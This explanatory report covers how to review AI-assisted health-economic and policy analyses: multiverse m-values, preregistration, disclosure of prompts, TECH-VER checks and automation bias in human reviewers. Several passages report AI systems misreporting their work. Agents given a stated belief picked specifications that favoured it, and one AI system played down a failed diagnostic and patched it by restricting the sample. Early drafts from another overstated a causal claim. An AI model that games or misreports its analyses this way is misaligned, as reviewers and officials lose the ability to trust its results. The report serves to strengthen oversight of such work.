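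The agents' notes show how bias entered their exploration, through which results they accepted and which they kept questioning. Two agents obtained almost the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. That adjustment is legitimate, and it did not favor the agent's belief, since across all the agents' specifications it made a positive result slightly less likely.

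The choice of how to measure immigration had a much larger effect. Analysts can reasonably use either the share of residents born abroad or the flow of people arriving and leaving. With other choices held equal, using the share cut the odds of a positive result by 89%, while using the flow raised them about fivefold. The pro-immigration agents used the flow more often and the share less often.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents barely responded to a stated belief. The results probably differ because Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 specifications and reminded it of its perspective in each round. A belief had little effect on the first attempt in either study, but it mattered once the agent had many results to choose from. An official who mentions a preferred answer once and asks for one analysis therefore runs a smaller risk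 than one who keeps asking for another version.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, to measure how unusual a reported result is among the results an analyst could have reported. It is the probability that an analysis path without major errors, applied to the same data, would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. It complements the p-value, which is the probability that the same analysis, applied to new data, would give a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

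If t is the reported result and T is the result of a randomly drawn analysis path, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Suppose a report finds that the telephone programme prevents nine returns to hospital per 100 patients. A reviewer has AI agents run 100 other acceptable specifications, and four of them give nine or more, so the share in that tail is 0.04. If the reviewer had decided beforehand to check only for exaggerated benefits, the m-value would be 0.04. Otherwise the reviewer doubles it to 0.08, because a result at the other end would have been just as unusual. With doubling, a result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1.

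A share estimated from a hundred specifications is only a rough estimate. The standard error of a share of 0.04 is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100), or about 0.02, so the doubled value of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.04. The uncertainty is larger if the specifications came from only a few agent runs, because each agent builds on its earlier attempts.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected more than 6,000 specifications from agents with each of the two beliefs and from agents with neither, and kept the 4,392 that passed AI review. The agent runs cost about $100. The researchers compared 897 specifications from the 42 human teams with this collection. If the teams had reported typical results, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One anti-immigration analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming by the usual standard, and an m-value of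 0.03.

Across specifications, the middle 95% of the agents' estimates also spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. An official who took one such interval at face value would have greatly underestimated how much the answer could change with the specification.

A small m-value does not prove that anyone searched for the result, or that the result is wrong. An expert may choose an uncommon specification because it is better. In the eye-disease study by Wu and colleagues, the correct cohort would have looked like an outlier among the runs in which Claude wrote its own plan.

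### Which paths the agents take

The m-value therefore depends on which specifications the agents sample. Huang and colleagues compared the choices of AI agents with those of the 164 human teams in #fincap, a project in which the teams tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. They gave the teams' instructions to an agent running on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and obtained 158 complete runs.

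On the question of whether the market had become more or less efficient over the years, the two groups made very different choices.

| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a straight trend line | 36% | 100% |
| Averaged relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Removed or capped outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Used daily data | 32% | 1% |
| Left out the opening and closing periods | 24% | 0% |

As a result, the AI estimates were usually closer together than the human ones, with the middle 80% spanning a narrower range on five of the six hypotheses. But they centred on different values. On market efficiency, the median AI run reported a fall of 0.2% a year and the median human team a fall of 1.1%. When Huang and colleagues recalculated every result using a standard version of the choices behind it, the gap widened to a rise of 3.5% for the AI runs and a fall of 4.8% for the human teams. Three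 other OpenAI models made similar choices, so a second opinion from one of them would have added little.

Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human results an "AI error", but nobody knows the correct answers. Some departures were improvements. The AI runs avoided averaging daily relative changes and scaling them up to a year, a method that biases the trend downwards. Some human estimates fell below −100,000% a year when recalculated in the standard way. Menkveld (2026), in a post also titled *AI “Errors”*, accepts that the human results are a debatable standard.

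O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, also objects that repeated runs of one system resemble one judge ruling on the same case on different days, while the human results resemble rulings by many judges. Some of the AI runs' greater agreement therefore comes from how the comparison was set up. Feedback over four stages of peer review also cut the range of the middle half of the human teams' estimates by 47%, and the AI runs had no such review. O'Donovan asks whether the fault lies in the language model or in the prompt, and proposes testing a prompt that requires the agent to discuss outliers and data frequency.

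The m-value can mislead if every agent omits the same step, because that step will be missing from the whole comparison. If no agent removed outliers, for example, a report whose author removed them for good reason could look extreme, while a report that wrongly kept them would look typical. Miao and colleagues have some evidence against this concern. They instructed their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, which gave a wider sample of analyses than repeated single attempts would. When they rebuilt the collection with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. But two language models trained on much the same literature can overlook the same steps, and about a fifth of the human specifications used types of method that the agents had not used at all.

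### Fixing the plan in advance

An analyst who commits to a plan before seeing any results has less room to choose a convenient answer, especially if the plan is detailed. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate and still found large differences. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues prescribed how to measure both immigration and support for welfare, but the gap between the two groups of agents remained.

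A more detailed plan narrows the range of estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented specification of one of the 29 human teams that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. This shows that the team had written down the choices that mattered, but not that those choices were the best ones. If a plan leaves out an important adjustment, every analysis that follows the plan will leave it out too.

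A dated analysis plan is now weaker evidence that the analysts chose their method before seeing the results. Someone with access to the data can have an AI agent run 100 specifications in a quarter of an hour, see which ones favour the preferred answer, and then write a plan that produces it. The department that commissions the analysis can prevent this only if it receives the plan before it releases the data. That is impossible when the data are already public, as they are for many health surveys.

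### Disclosing prompts and all runs

Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish their exact prompts, as they do their code and data. The prompts would show reviewers whether someone had asked for supporting evidence, which the finished report may not reveal. They are most useful with a log of every run, because repeatedly asking for a new version is a form of search even if each request is neutral.

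The written report is a poor substitute for such a log because readers can't recover many of the analyst's choices from it. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a system that uses language models to extract analysts' choices from their code. They applied it to 204 of the AI football analyses by Bertran and colleagues and to 19 by human teams. From the written reports alone, they could recover about 64% of the choices in the AI analyses' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code.

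ForkSCOPE also shows how hard it is to list the relevant choices beforehand. It found 317 points where the analyses diverged. Among the most common choices it identified, 60% had no counterpart in the list that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up. Only 17 of the 317 points were contested and reached by at least a quarter of the analyses. A reviewer could examine those 17, but not all 317. The choice most strongly associated with the verdict on referees was how to calculate the standard errors, a technical detail that many readers would skip.

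These figures come from one dataset, and repeated runs of the final grouping step on identical input gave between 281 and 317 points. Extracting and organising the choices cost about $800, several times what Miao and colleagues would have paid to produce 160 analyses.

Disclosure also depends on honesty. An analyst can try specifications in a private account and publish a complete log of the one session that went well. A department can reduce this risk by requiring analysts to work in a computing environment that it controls, that records every run, and that the data cannot leave.

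### Reporting the spread

An analyst can also report results from many specifications instead of one. For a drug, the report could chart the cost per QALY under every acceptable combination of data, quality-of-life values and assumptions about how long the benefit lasts. If every result is below £25,000, the lower end of NICE's range, the disputed choices do not affect whether the drug meets the threshold. If the results run from £18,000 to £45,000, whether it meets the threshold depends on those choices, and a committee shown only a single figure of £24,000 would not know that.

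The spread of results depends on who decides which specifications are acceptable. A company could add dozens of nearly identical specifications that favour its drug, which would move the median without adding information. A critic could add weak ones to make a solid result look doubtful. Counting specifications is a bad way to choose between conflicting results, because 90 analyses that share a mistaken assumption do not outweigh ten that avoid it. When the results fall on both sides of a threshold, the reviewer has to find the choices that move them across it, and someone who knows the disease and the data has to judge which of those choices to accept.

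## The checks that make up a thorough review

A thorough review uses nine checks to establish that the reported result is correct under its own specification. This has to happen before a reviewer can judge which specifications are acceptable. An invented example shows how one small error can get past eight of the checks.

A new treatment costs the health service £18,000 more per patient than the existing one and adds one year of life. A published survey of patients gives that year a quality weight of 0.50. Ignoring discounting, the cost per QALY is:

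£18,000 ÷ (1 year × 0.50) = £36,000

The AI system that built the workbook mistyped the weight as 0.75:

£18,000 ÷ (1 year × 0.75) = £24,000

### Whether the error changes the decision

The two results fall on either side of NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, by Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, reports that this range replaced one of £20,000 to £30,000 in March 2026, and that a committee may choose which value within the range it finds acceptable. The change covers only NICE's technology appraisals, which decide whether the health service should pay for a medicine or other health technology.

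NICE has no automatic cut-off. Under its committee manual, the decision normally rests on the estimate if that is below £25,000, and a committee that rejects the treatment must explain its doubts about the inputs or the certainty of the result. Above £35,000, the committee needs an increasingly strong case to recommend the treatment. The typing error would therefore probably turn a refusal into a recommendation. It might not if the disease is severe, because NICE can then multiply the QALYs by 1.2, which lowers the correct result to £30,000.

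NICE also uses net health benefit, which is the QALYs a treatment adds minus the QALYs the same money could provide elsewhere. Treating 1,000 patients costs an extra £18 million, which would provide 720 QALYs elsewhere at £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of the range. The treatment adds 500 QALYs with the correct weight, a net loss of 220, but the mistyped weight raises this to 750, an apparent net gain of 30. At £35,000 per QALY, the top of the range, the error turns a net loss of 14 into an apparent net gain of 236.

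### Stating the expected result

Before opening the output, the reviewer writes down roughly what the result should be. If a treatment costs £18,000 per extra year of life, its cost per QALY cannot be below £18,000, because a year of life adds at most one QALY. If the reviewer expects these patients to have a quality weight between 0.4 and 0.8, the result should lie between £22,500 and £45,000. A result of £12,000 would prove there was an error, but £24,000 would raise no suspicion.

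This check catches large errors. *TECH-VER* (Büyükkaramikli, Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues, 2019) describes one in a company's submission to NICE on pomalidomide, a drug for a blood cancer. The independent group that reviewed the submission quickly estimated how much care patients use each week, and the company's figure was very different. The company should have divided yearly use by 52, but had converted it into the probability of using a service in a given week. A patient who makes 52 visits a year at random times averages one visit a week, but has at least one visit in only about 63% of weeks.

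### Comparing the code with the plan

Next, the reviewer checks every definition, filter and formula in the code against the analysis plan. In the study by Wu and colleagues, this check would catch the strict inequality that led Claude to leave out 184 eyes, and the injection count that Claude's own plan had ruled out. Reading the calculations also exposes double counting. In a submission to NICE on the cancer drug ramucirumab, the company added the cost of side effects to hospital costs that already included stays caused by side effects.

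In the worked example, the plan lists the survey as the source of the quality weight but doesn't include the number. The code multiplies and divides as planned, so the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

A reviewer who only reads the code can miss problems caused by surprises in the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. The participants followed the AI's steps and checked whether the data made sense, often switching between the two, especially after noticing a problem.

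Two errors show why a reviewer needs to check both the code and the data. When asked for the top-rated Nivea products, the AI missed those listed under "Nivea Men". The filter for "Nivea" looks correct in the code, and the reviewer can find the problem only by looking at the brand names in the data. When asked how many items customers had returned, the AI counted units instead of distinct products. The data look normal, so the reviewer has to notice what the code counts.

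As a test of AI, the study is now mainly of historical interest, though wrong filters were still a leading cause of silent errors in Necula's 2026 tests. Its participants also checked under good conditions. They had practised on an analysis with an error in it, had no strict time limit and could ask what the data meant, so the study describes how people check but doesn't measure how many errors they find in ordinary work.

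### Tracing inputs to their sources

For each input, the reviewer opens the source publication or dataset and checks that the number, unit, year and patient group match. In the worked example, the reviewer finds the error by opening the survey and seeing 0.50.

Reviewers have to check values against their original source. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues tell reviewers to compare the quantitative model, the report that describes it and the original reference. If the same AI system wrote the model and the report, both will probably give the same value, so their agreement doesn't show that the value is correct.

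This check does not catch a number that was copied correctly but is unsuitable for the analysis. The survey might have covered patients much sicker than those who would receive the treatment, in which case 0.50 would be too low. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the number is suitable. Tracing is also slow because a real workbook has far more than three inputs, so a reviewer with little time needs a way to choose which to trace first.

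### Rerunning the analysis from raw data

The reviewer then reruns the whole analysis from the original data files, preferably on a different computer, and compares the new output with every number in the report. This catches figures typed in by hand, results left over from an older version and steps missing from the code.

Analysts often prepare inputs in separate software before entering them in a workbook. The group reviewing a company's submission on secukinumab, a drug for inflammatory arthritis of the spine, could not reproduce the company's result for one such calculation, which led the group to an error in the probabilities that patients would respond to each treatment. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues advise reviewers to record any calculation they cannot open as missing, so that nobody assumes it is correct.

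A rerun repeats every mistake in the code and the inputs. The workbook with the wrong quality weight gives £24,000 each time.

### Testing extreme values

A reviewer can set some inputs to values for which the right answer is known in advance. If the reviewer sets every quality weight to 1, for example, QALYs must equal years of life. The table shows six such tests applied to the treatment's added costs and benefits.

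| Test | Expected result | With 0.50 | With 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set quality weights to 1 | QALYs equal life-years | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Set quality weights to 0 | No QALYs | 0 | 0 |
| Set all costs to 0 | No costs | £0 | £0 |
| Make both treatments equally effective | No QALY gain | 0 | 0 |
| Compare life-years with QALYs | More life-years | 1 and 0.50 | 1 and 0.75 |
| Double the added survival | QALY gain doubles | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.50 |

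The workbook with the mistyped weight passes all of these tests. Those that set the weight to 0 or 1 overwrite the mistake, and the others only check whether the results are consistent with each other. NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) has 14 similar tests, which NICE used on a quantitative model of asthma treatment and has since updated for internal use. The mistyped weight would pass all 14 because none of them compares an input with its source. Another common test, which compares the weight with that of the general population, would also miss the error if people of the same age average more than 0.75.

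An error in the transition probabilities, which set the share of patients who move between groups, can be much easier to find. Suppose each month 85% of stable patients should stay stable, 10% should get worse and 5% should die. If the AI system enters 0.90 for the first figure, the three add up to 1.05, and 1,000 stable patients become 1,050 people after a month. A reviewer can find this in seconds by adding up the patients. *The cost-effectiveness of unilateral cochlear implants in UK adults* reports checking that probabilities sum to one, and testing extreme values to compare the results with expectations set beforehand.

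Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 doesn't catch two that have been swapped. Swapping a 5% chance of dying with a 10% chance of getting worse leaves the total at 1 but doubles the predicted deaths.

Simple tests of this kind could have caught errors in real submissions. The workbook for idelalisib, a lymphoma drug, sometimes showed a negative number of patients moving between some groups. It also drew a new time of death for each patient every month, as if the disease had just progressed, which overstated survival. Comparing the simulated survival times with the data behind them would have revealed the overstatement.

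A test with a known answer can find errors too small to notice otherwise. One group of students discounted costs in month t by dividing them by (1 + 0.035/12)ᵗ, when the correct divisor for a rate of 3.5% a year is 1.035^(t/12). After 12 months the divisor should be exactly 1.035, but theirs was 1.0356. The difference is trivial in the first year, but it makes the discounted value of costs 30 years away about 1.6% too low.

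### Running diagnostics

Diagnostics test whether the data fit the assumptions of a statistical method. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a diagnostic changed the outcome. The paper's AI system tried to estimate whether a health insurance scheme for rural China had reduced inflammation, measured by a blood test. It compared the change among rural residents with the change among urban residents over the same years. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme, so analysts check whether their trends were parallel before it began, and in this case they clearly were not.

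In early drafts, the AI system played down the failed diagnostic and tried to fix the problem by restricting the sample. Later rounds of review treated the problem as a reason not to publish, and the person in charge then refused to approve the study. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether anyone ran a diagnostic and what the analyst did if it failed.

Passing a diagnostic doesn't prove that the assumption holds. Two groups can move in parallel for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the policy. Diagnostics also test how well data fit a method, so they can't check a single number copied from a survey, such as the quality weight.

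### Varying the assumptions

Next, the reviewer changes inputs and assumptions to see whether the result crosses a value at which the decision could change. For example, NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes a company's AI tool that adapted a US quantitative model of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, for the UK. The cost per QALY was £190,000 or £250,000, depending on whether the quality-of-life weights changed with age. Both figures are far above £35,000, the top of the standard range, so a committee using that range would not need to decide whether the weights should change with age.

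A break-even calculation works backwards from the threshold to the input. In the worked example, the quality weight at which the treatment costs exactly £25,000 per QALY is:

£18,000 ÷ £25,000 = 0.72

The workbook has 0.75, so an error of 0.03 would move the result into NICE's range. That gives a reviewer good reason to open the survey.

The calculation identifies inputs where a small error matters, but not which input is wrong. The result would also reach £25,000 if the extra cost were £18,750 or the added survival were 0.96 years. Both changes are about 4%, so the reviewer should trace all three inputs. In a large workbook, most inputs would have to change much more than that, so few would need tracing first. Doing this calculation early therefore makes sense when there is no time to trace everything. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues similarly allow a reviewer to find the most influential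 inputs first and concentrate on those.

Changing one input at a time can miss combined effects. A weight 2% lower and a cost just over 2% higher would together push the result past £25,000, though neither would do so alone.

Software that varies the inputs automatically can also skip the one that matters most. In a submission on a hepatitis C treatment, every patient in a small subgroup had responded, so the company entered the uncertainty in the response rate as zero, and the software never varied it. Once the reviewing group corrected this, the response rate became by far the most influential input, and the probability that the treatment was cost-effective for that subgroup fell by 66%.

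### Rebuilding the key result

A second person rewrites the calculation for the most important figure without looking at the original code. This can reveal mistakes that people miss when they read a formula. One group of students had swapped the quality weights of two treatments, and their teachers noticed when they compared the results, period by period, with a parallel version.

The second person also has to collect the inputs again, because anyone who copies them from the workbook will get £24,000 and seem to confirm that figure. Another run of the same language model is a poor substitute for a second person.

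When two versions of a model disagree, someone still has to find out why. Before adapting the lecanemab model, the AI tool rebuilt the US original and got $360,000 per QALY, 53% more than the published $236,000. NICE thinks the likely reason was that the two versions started from different costs for each age. The developers judged the rebuilt version good enough for testing the adaptation, but a reviewer checking the published figure would have had to investigate the difference further.

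One way to find out why two versions of an analysis give different results is to run both with the same inputs. The UK cochlear implant study ran its quantitative model with the inputs from an earlier NICE report, so any remaining difference had to come from the structure or the arithmetic.

A disagreement between two analyses can be useful even when no error caused it. The group reviewing a submission on ribociclib, a breast cancer drug, noticed that patients on standard care fared differently than in the submission for a similar drug. The two companies had made different structural assumptions, but the difference prompted the group to look more closely, and it found errors.

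### Comparing the written claims with the numbers

Finally, the reviewer checks each claim in the report against the number it is based on. This catches wrong units, results reported in the wrong direction, and costs that don't add up to the total because some are listed under two headings. It also catches misused terms. For instance, one treatment "dominates" another only if it is at least as good on both cost and effect and better on one of them.

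A claim can also go further than the method allows. In another study by Zhu and colleagues' AI system, older people in China spent more on outpatient care after they joined an insurance scheme for urban employees. Early drafts described the increase as an effect of the insurance. But people tended to join around retirement, and poor health can lead to retirement, so the extra spending might reflect illness. The final version reported only an association and toned down its policy claims.

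Comparing a report with its workbook cannot reveal an error that appears in both. If the workbook wrongly calculates the treatment's cost as £24,000 per QALY, just below NICE's range, a report that repeats the figure will still pass the check.

### The TECH-VER checklist

Büyükkaramikli and colleagues, at Erasmus University Rotterdam, turned many of these checks into a checklist called TECH-VER, short for technical verification. Health economists already had guidance to verify their quantitative models, but few instructions for doing it. The researchers searched 3,451 records and found only three documents with lists of tests. They combined these with their own tests and tried them on models from companies, consultancies, universities and students. They then read each model cell by cell or line by line, and whenever they found an error that the tests had missed, they added or changed a test.

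The checklist has five stages:

- the calculations that turn source data into inputs
- the movement of patients between groups, and the costs and QALYs attached to each group
- the totals and the cost per QALY
- the analysis of uncertainty
- overall checks, such as comparisons with other studies

In each of the first four, the reviewer starts by locating the calculations and comparing them with the report and the original source. This is the step that would find the mistyped 0.75. The reviewer then runs black-box tests, changing an input to see whether the output responds as expected. Next, the reviewer does white-box testing, which means reading the formulas, for a few crucial calculations and wherever a black-box test gave an unexpected result. The reviewer rebuilds a calculation only if reading it doesn't explain that result or the code is too tangled to follow.

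The order saves time because the slowest work comes last and is often unnecessary. But it relies partly on errors causing strange output, and many silent errors in AI-written code don't cause any. The code that dropped 184 eyes would have responded normally to every change of input. When reading the crucial calculations in an AI-produced analysis, the reviewer should therefore always include the definition of the sample and the main formula.

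Büyükkaramikli and colleagues deliberately left a score out of their checklist because a high score could create false confidence. They warn that a quantitative model can still contain errors after a reviewer completes the checklist, since much depends on the reviewer's experience and attention.

Researchers still use TECH-VER. *Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing to alleviate loneliness in Spain* reports an independent check against it, and *A Cardiovascular Care Pathway Supported by Remote Patient Management*, a Dutch study, includes the completed checklist. Publishing the checklist lets later reviewers see which tests were already done.

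Longer lists now exist. Tokarz, Szende and Veljanoska, in *Technical Validation of Health Economic Models*, found that only 8 of 30 publications on checking health economic models dealt with technical correctness. They combined the tests from those eight and added their own, for a total of 130. AI tools can run some of these lists, but a longer list of internal tests would still miss the wrong quality weight.

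### Human approval between stages

If reviewers wait until the analysis is finished, a bad decision at the start can waste all the later work. Zhu and colleagues tested a system called HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), in which a person must first approve the research question. The person then approves the method for separating cause from coincidence before seeing the final estimates, and lastly approves publication. HLER uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose ideas, criticise methods and write, but fixed R programs prepare the data and calculate the estimates.

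The comparison system used the same language model and the same instructions for the shared tasks, but Claude also wrote the code for the data and the estimates, and nobody approved any of the work. Each system ran 25 studies on each of four datasets: UK Biobank, two surveys of Chinese households and older adults, and a population register from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts judged every study by majority vote.

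| Share of 100 studies | Comparison system | HLER |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible with the data | 63% | 17% |
| No credible way to identify cause | 69% | 35% |
| Results and text inconsistent | 71% | 22% |
| Counted as a failure overall | 72% | 16% |

HLER's overall figure counts only 16 studies as failures, even though 35 failed on cause, probably because Zhu and colleagues counted a study as a success if a person refused to publish it because of a flaw. That makes sense for an official, because a refusal protects them from a bad analysis. But the comparison system had no way to refuse, so the fall in the failure rate from 72% to 16% exaggerates how much the analyses improved. The share without a credible way to identify cause roughly halved.

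A further 80 runs on the two surveys were designed to separate the effects of human approval and fixed programs. The failure rate was 20% with both, 35% without human approval, 45% without the fixed programs and 70% with neither. Each figure comes from only 20 runs. With the fixed programs in place, runs with human approval had three fewer failures than runs without it, which could easily be chance.

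The gap between the two systems was widest on the Qing-dynasty register, where 88% of the comparison system's studies failed and 16% of HLER's did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people add most when the data are unfamiliar to the language model. A search of the medical database PubMed found two results for the register and 18,601 for UK Biobank. The idea is plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

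The experiment provides little evidence about silent errors in code. The experts judged a record containing the question, the method, the results and a draft paper, and they named data processing as the main fault in only one failed study from each system. Zhu and colleagues also did not measure how long people spent on each approval. None of the three approvals requires anyone to open a source, so a mistyped quality weight could pass them all.

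### Whether the analyst can explain the result

Reviewers often rely on the analyst to answer questions, but an analyst who left the work to an AI system may not be able to. In the case study by White and colleagues, one analyst used a language model to rebuild an Excel workbook twice, once by delegating the work in one go and once by building it piece by piece. When quizzed without looking at the code, the analyst scored 66% on the delegated version and 82.5% on the other. The analyst also made 14 unverified claims about the delegated version's code, compared with one about the other version's.

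This is weak evidence because it comes from one person who knew which version was which and may have learned from building the same thing twice, and because language models graded the answers. It still suggests a quick test, in which the reviewer asks the analyst to show where the quality weight enters the workbook and which page of the survey it came from. In the worked example, an analyst who looked for that page would find the 0.50.

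## Why reviewers accept confident wrong results, and what reduces it

A reviewer who knows all nine checks can still skip the one that would catch the error. In the worked example, a reviewer who opened the survey would find that the quality weight is 0.50, not 0.75, but one who already believes the workbook has little reason to check the survey.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In an error of commission, a reviewer might see 0.50 in the survey but keep 0.75 because the AI system explained it well. In an error of omission,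 a reviewer might not look for double counting because an AI checker reported no problems.

### Checking figures against a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues measured how well people check single figures in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables each from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with one figure, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, "according to the AI". Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect, with the table and the rules for what counts on the same screen.

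The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using the kinds of error that language models had made on such tables, so they knew which figures were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants judged about two thirds of the seven correctly, which is modest because marking every figure as wrong would have scored four out of seven, or 57%.

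| Error in the AI's figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure breaks a rule about what to count | 31% |

Participants could find a mistyped digit or a figure from the wrong year just by comparing the number with the table, but to find a figure that broke a rule, they had to understand the rule, for example that the figure must cover the whole company. Language models still make mistakes of this second kind, as the gout example showed, and participants caught fewer than a third of those in this study. Even the 82% is probably higher than a reviewer would manage in ordinary work, where the source is seldom on the same screen as the number.

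A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Their attitudes predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth, on top of £1.95 in pay, made no difference.

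The experiment did not assign attitudes at random, so making a reviewer more sceptical might not have the same effect. The participants were also online workers without expertise in emissions accounting. Because every figure carried the AI label, the experiment cannot separate the errors people missed because of the label from those they would have missed anyway.

### Reading an account of an analysis

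Officials more often read a description of an analysis than a single figure. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this kind of review with ten marketing and sales professionals who had university degrees but no professional experience in programming or data science. They assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the code and a plain-language account of the methods and results. Participants saw only the account, which the researchers corrected where it did not match the code.

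Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. The three best reviewers received a $6 bonus on top of $8. Virk and Liu first had participants restate the methods in their own words to make sure they read carefully.

The participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. One task was to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. Most did not object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales.

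In another task, the AI chose between two forecasting methods and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 134 million. A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies". The square root of that error, about 11,600, is a typical forecasting error in the units of sales. A reviewer would have to compare it with weekly sales to know whether the forecasts were any good.

Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. This weakness also matters in policy analysis, where an account can describe every step it includes correctly but leave out an important adjustment.

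Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence cannot explain the failures, because participants had warnings and a financial reason to find mistakes. They think participants struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. The study had no group without warnings, so it cannot rule out that the warnings helped somewhat, but they were clearly not enough. Ten people are too few to estimate a detection rate for business users in general.

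### Fluent and detailed text

A colleague who can explain a result fluently and in detail often understands it, but a language model can explain a wrong result just as fluently and in as much detail. Fluency and detail can therefore mislead reviewers of a model's work.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge from such explanations whether an answer is correct. In the study, 301 people saw questions with an AI system's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, they would rate a right answer above a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The probabilities that the language models had calculated internally were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had information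 about their own reliability that their text did not convey.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the language model. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the system was, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with long explanations but no better at telling which were right. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the finding is about how people read.

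*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a different task. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61% to 63%.

The evidence that polished wording misleads people is weaker than the evidence about length. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no studies testing this directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some trainees named fluent answers as a possible source of bias. Three recalled a case in which AI output had been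 in danger of strongly influencing them.

More recent language models can also state conclusions with too much certainty, as Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes did in the brain-imaging tasks of *NIBench*. Confident wording in a report is therefore not evidence that the data support the conclusion.

### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has already seen and adjust it too little. A reviewer who first reads that a treatment costs £24,000 per QALY may find anything from £20,000 to £30,000 plausible. Without that number, the same reviewer might have expected £35,000.

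Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) studied clinical decisions made with numerical AI advice in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Some estimates were deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

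| Residents | Correct decisions with a right estimate | Correct decisions with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging and could form their own estimate from the findings. The early-stage residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. Despite having some doubt, they often made the wrong decision, apparently because they didn't know enough to replace the estimate with their own.

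Each group had only ten residents, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The reports also gave a short interpretation next to each percentage, so anchoring on the number was probably not the only cause. But the result fits the case of two officials reading the same cost per QALY, one who knows the disease well and one who doesn't.

### The effort of checking

A reviewer can accept a figure in a second, but rejecting it may mean finding the source, working out the correct value and explaining the change to colleagues. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of a small amount of extra work by requiring half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The other half only had to mark it.

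People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. This would usually be a bad trade-off in a policy analysis, because a missed error can change the decision, while a false alarm only takes time to check against the source.

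Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag problems and another resolve them, so that flagging a problem does not create more work for the person who flags it. A department could do the same by letting reviewers send a doubtful input back to the analyst, who then has to supply its source.

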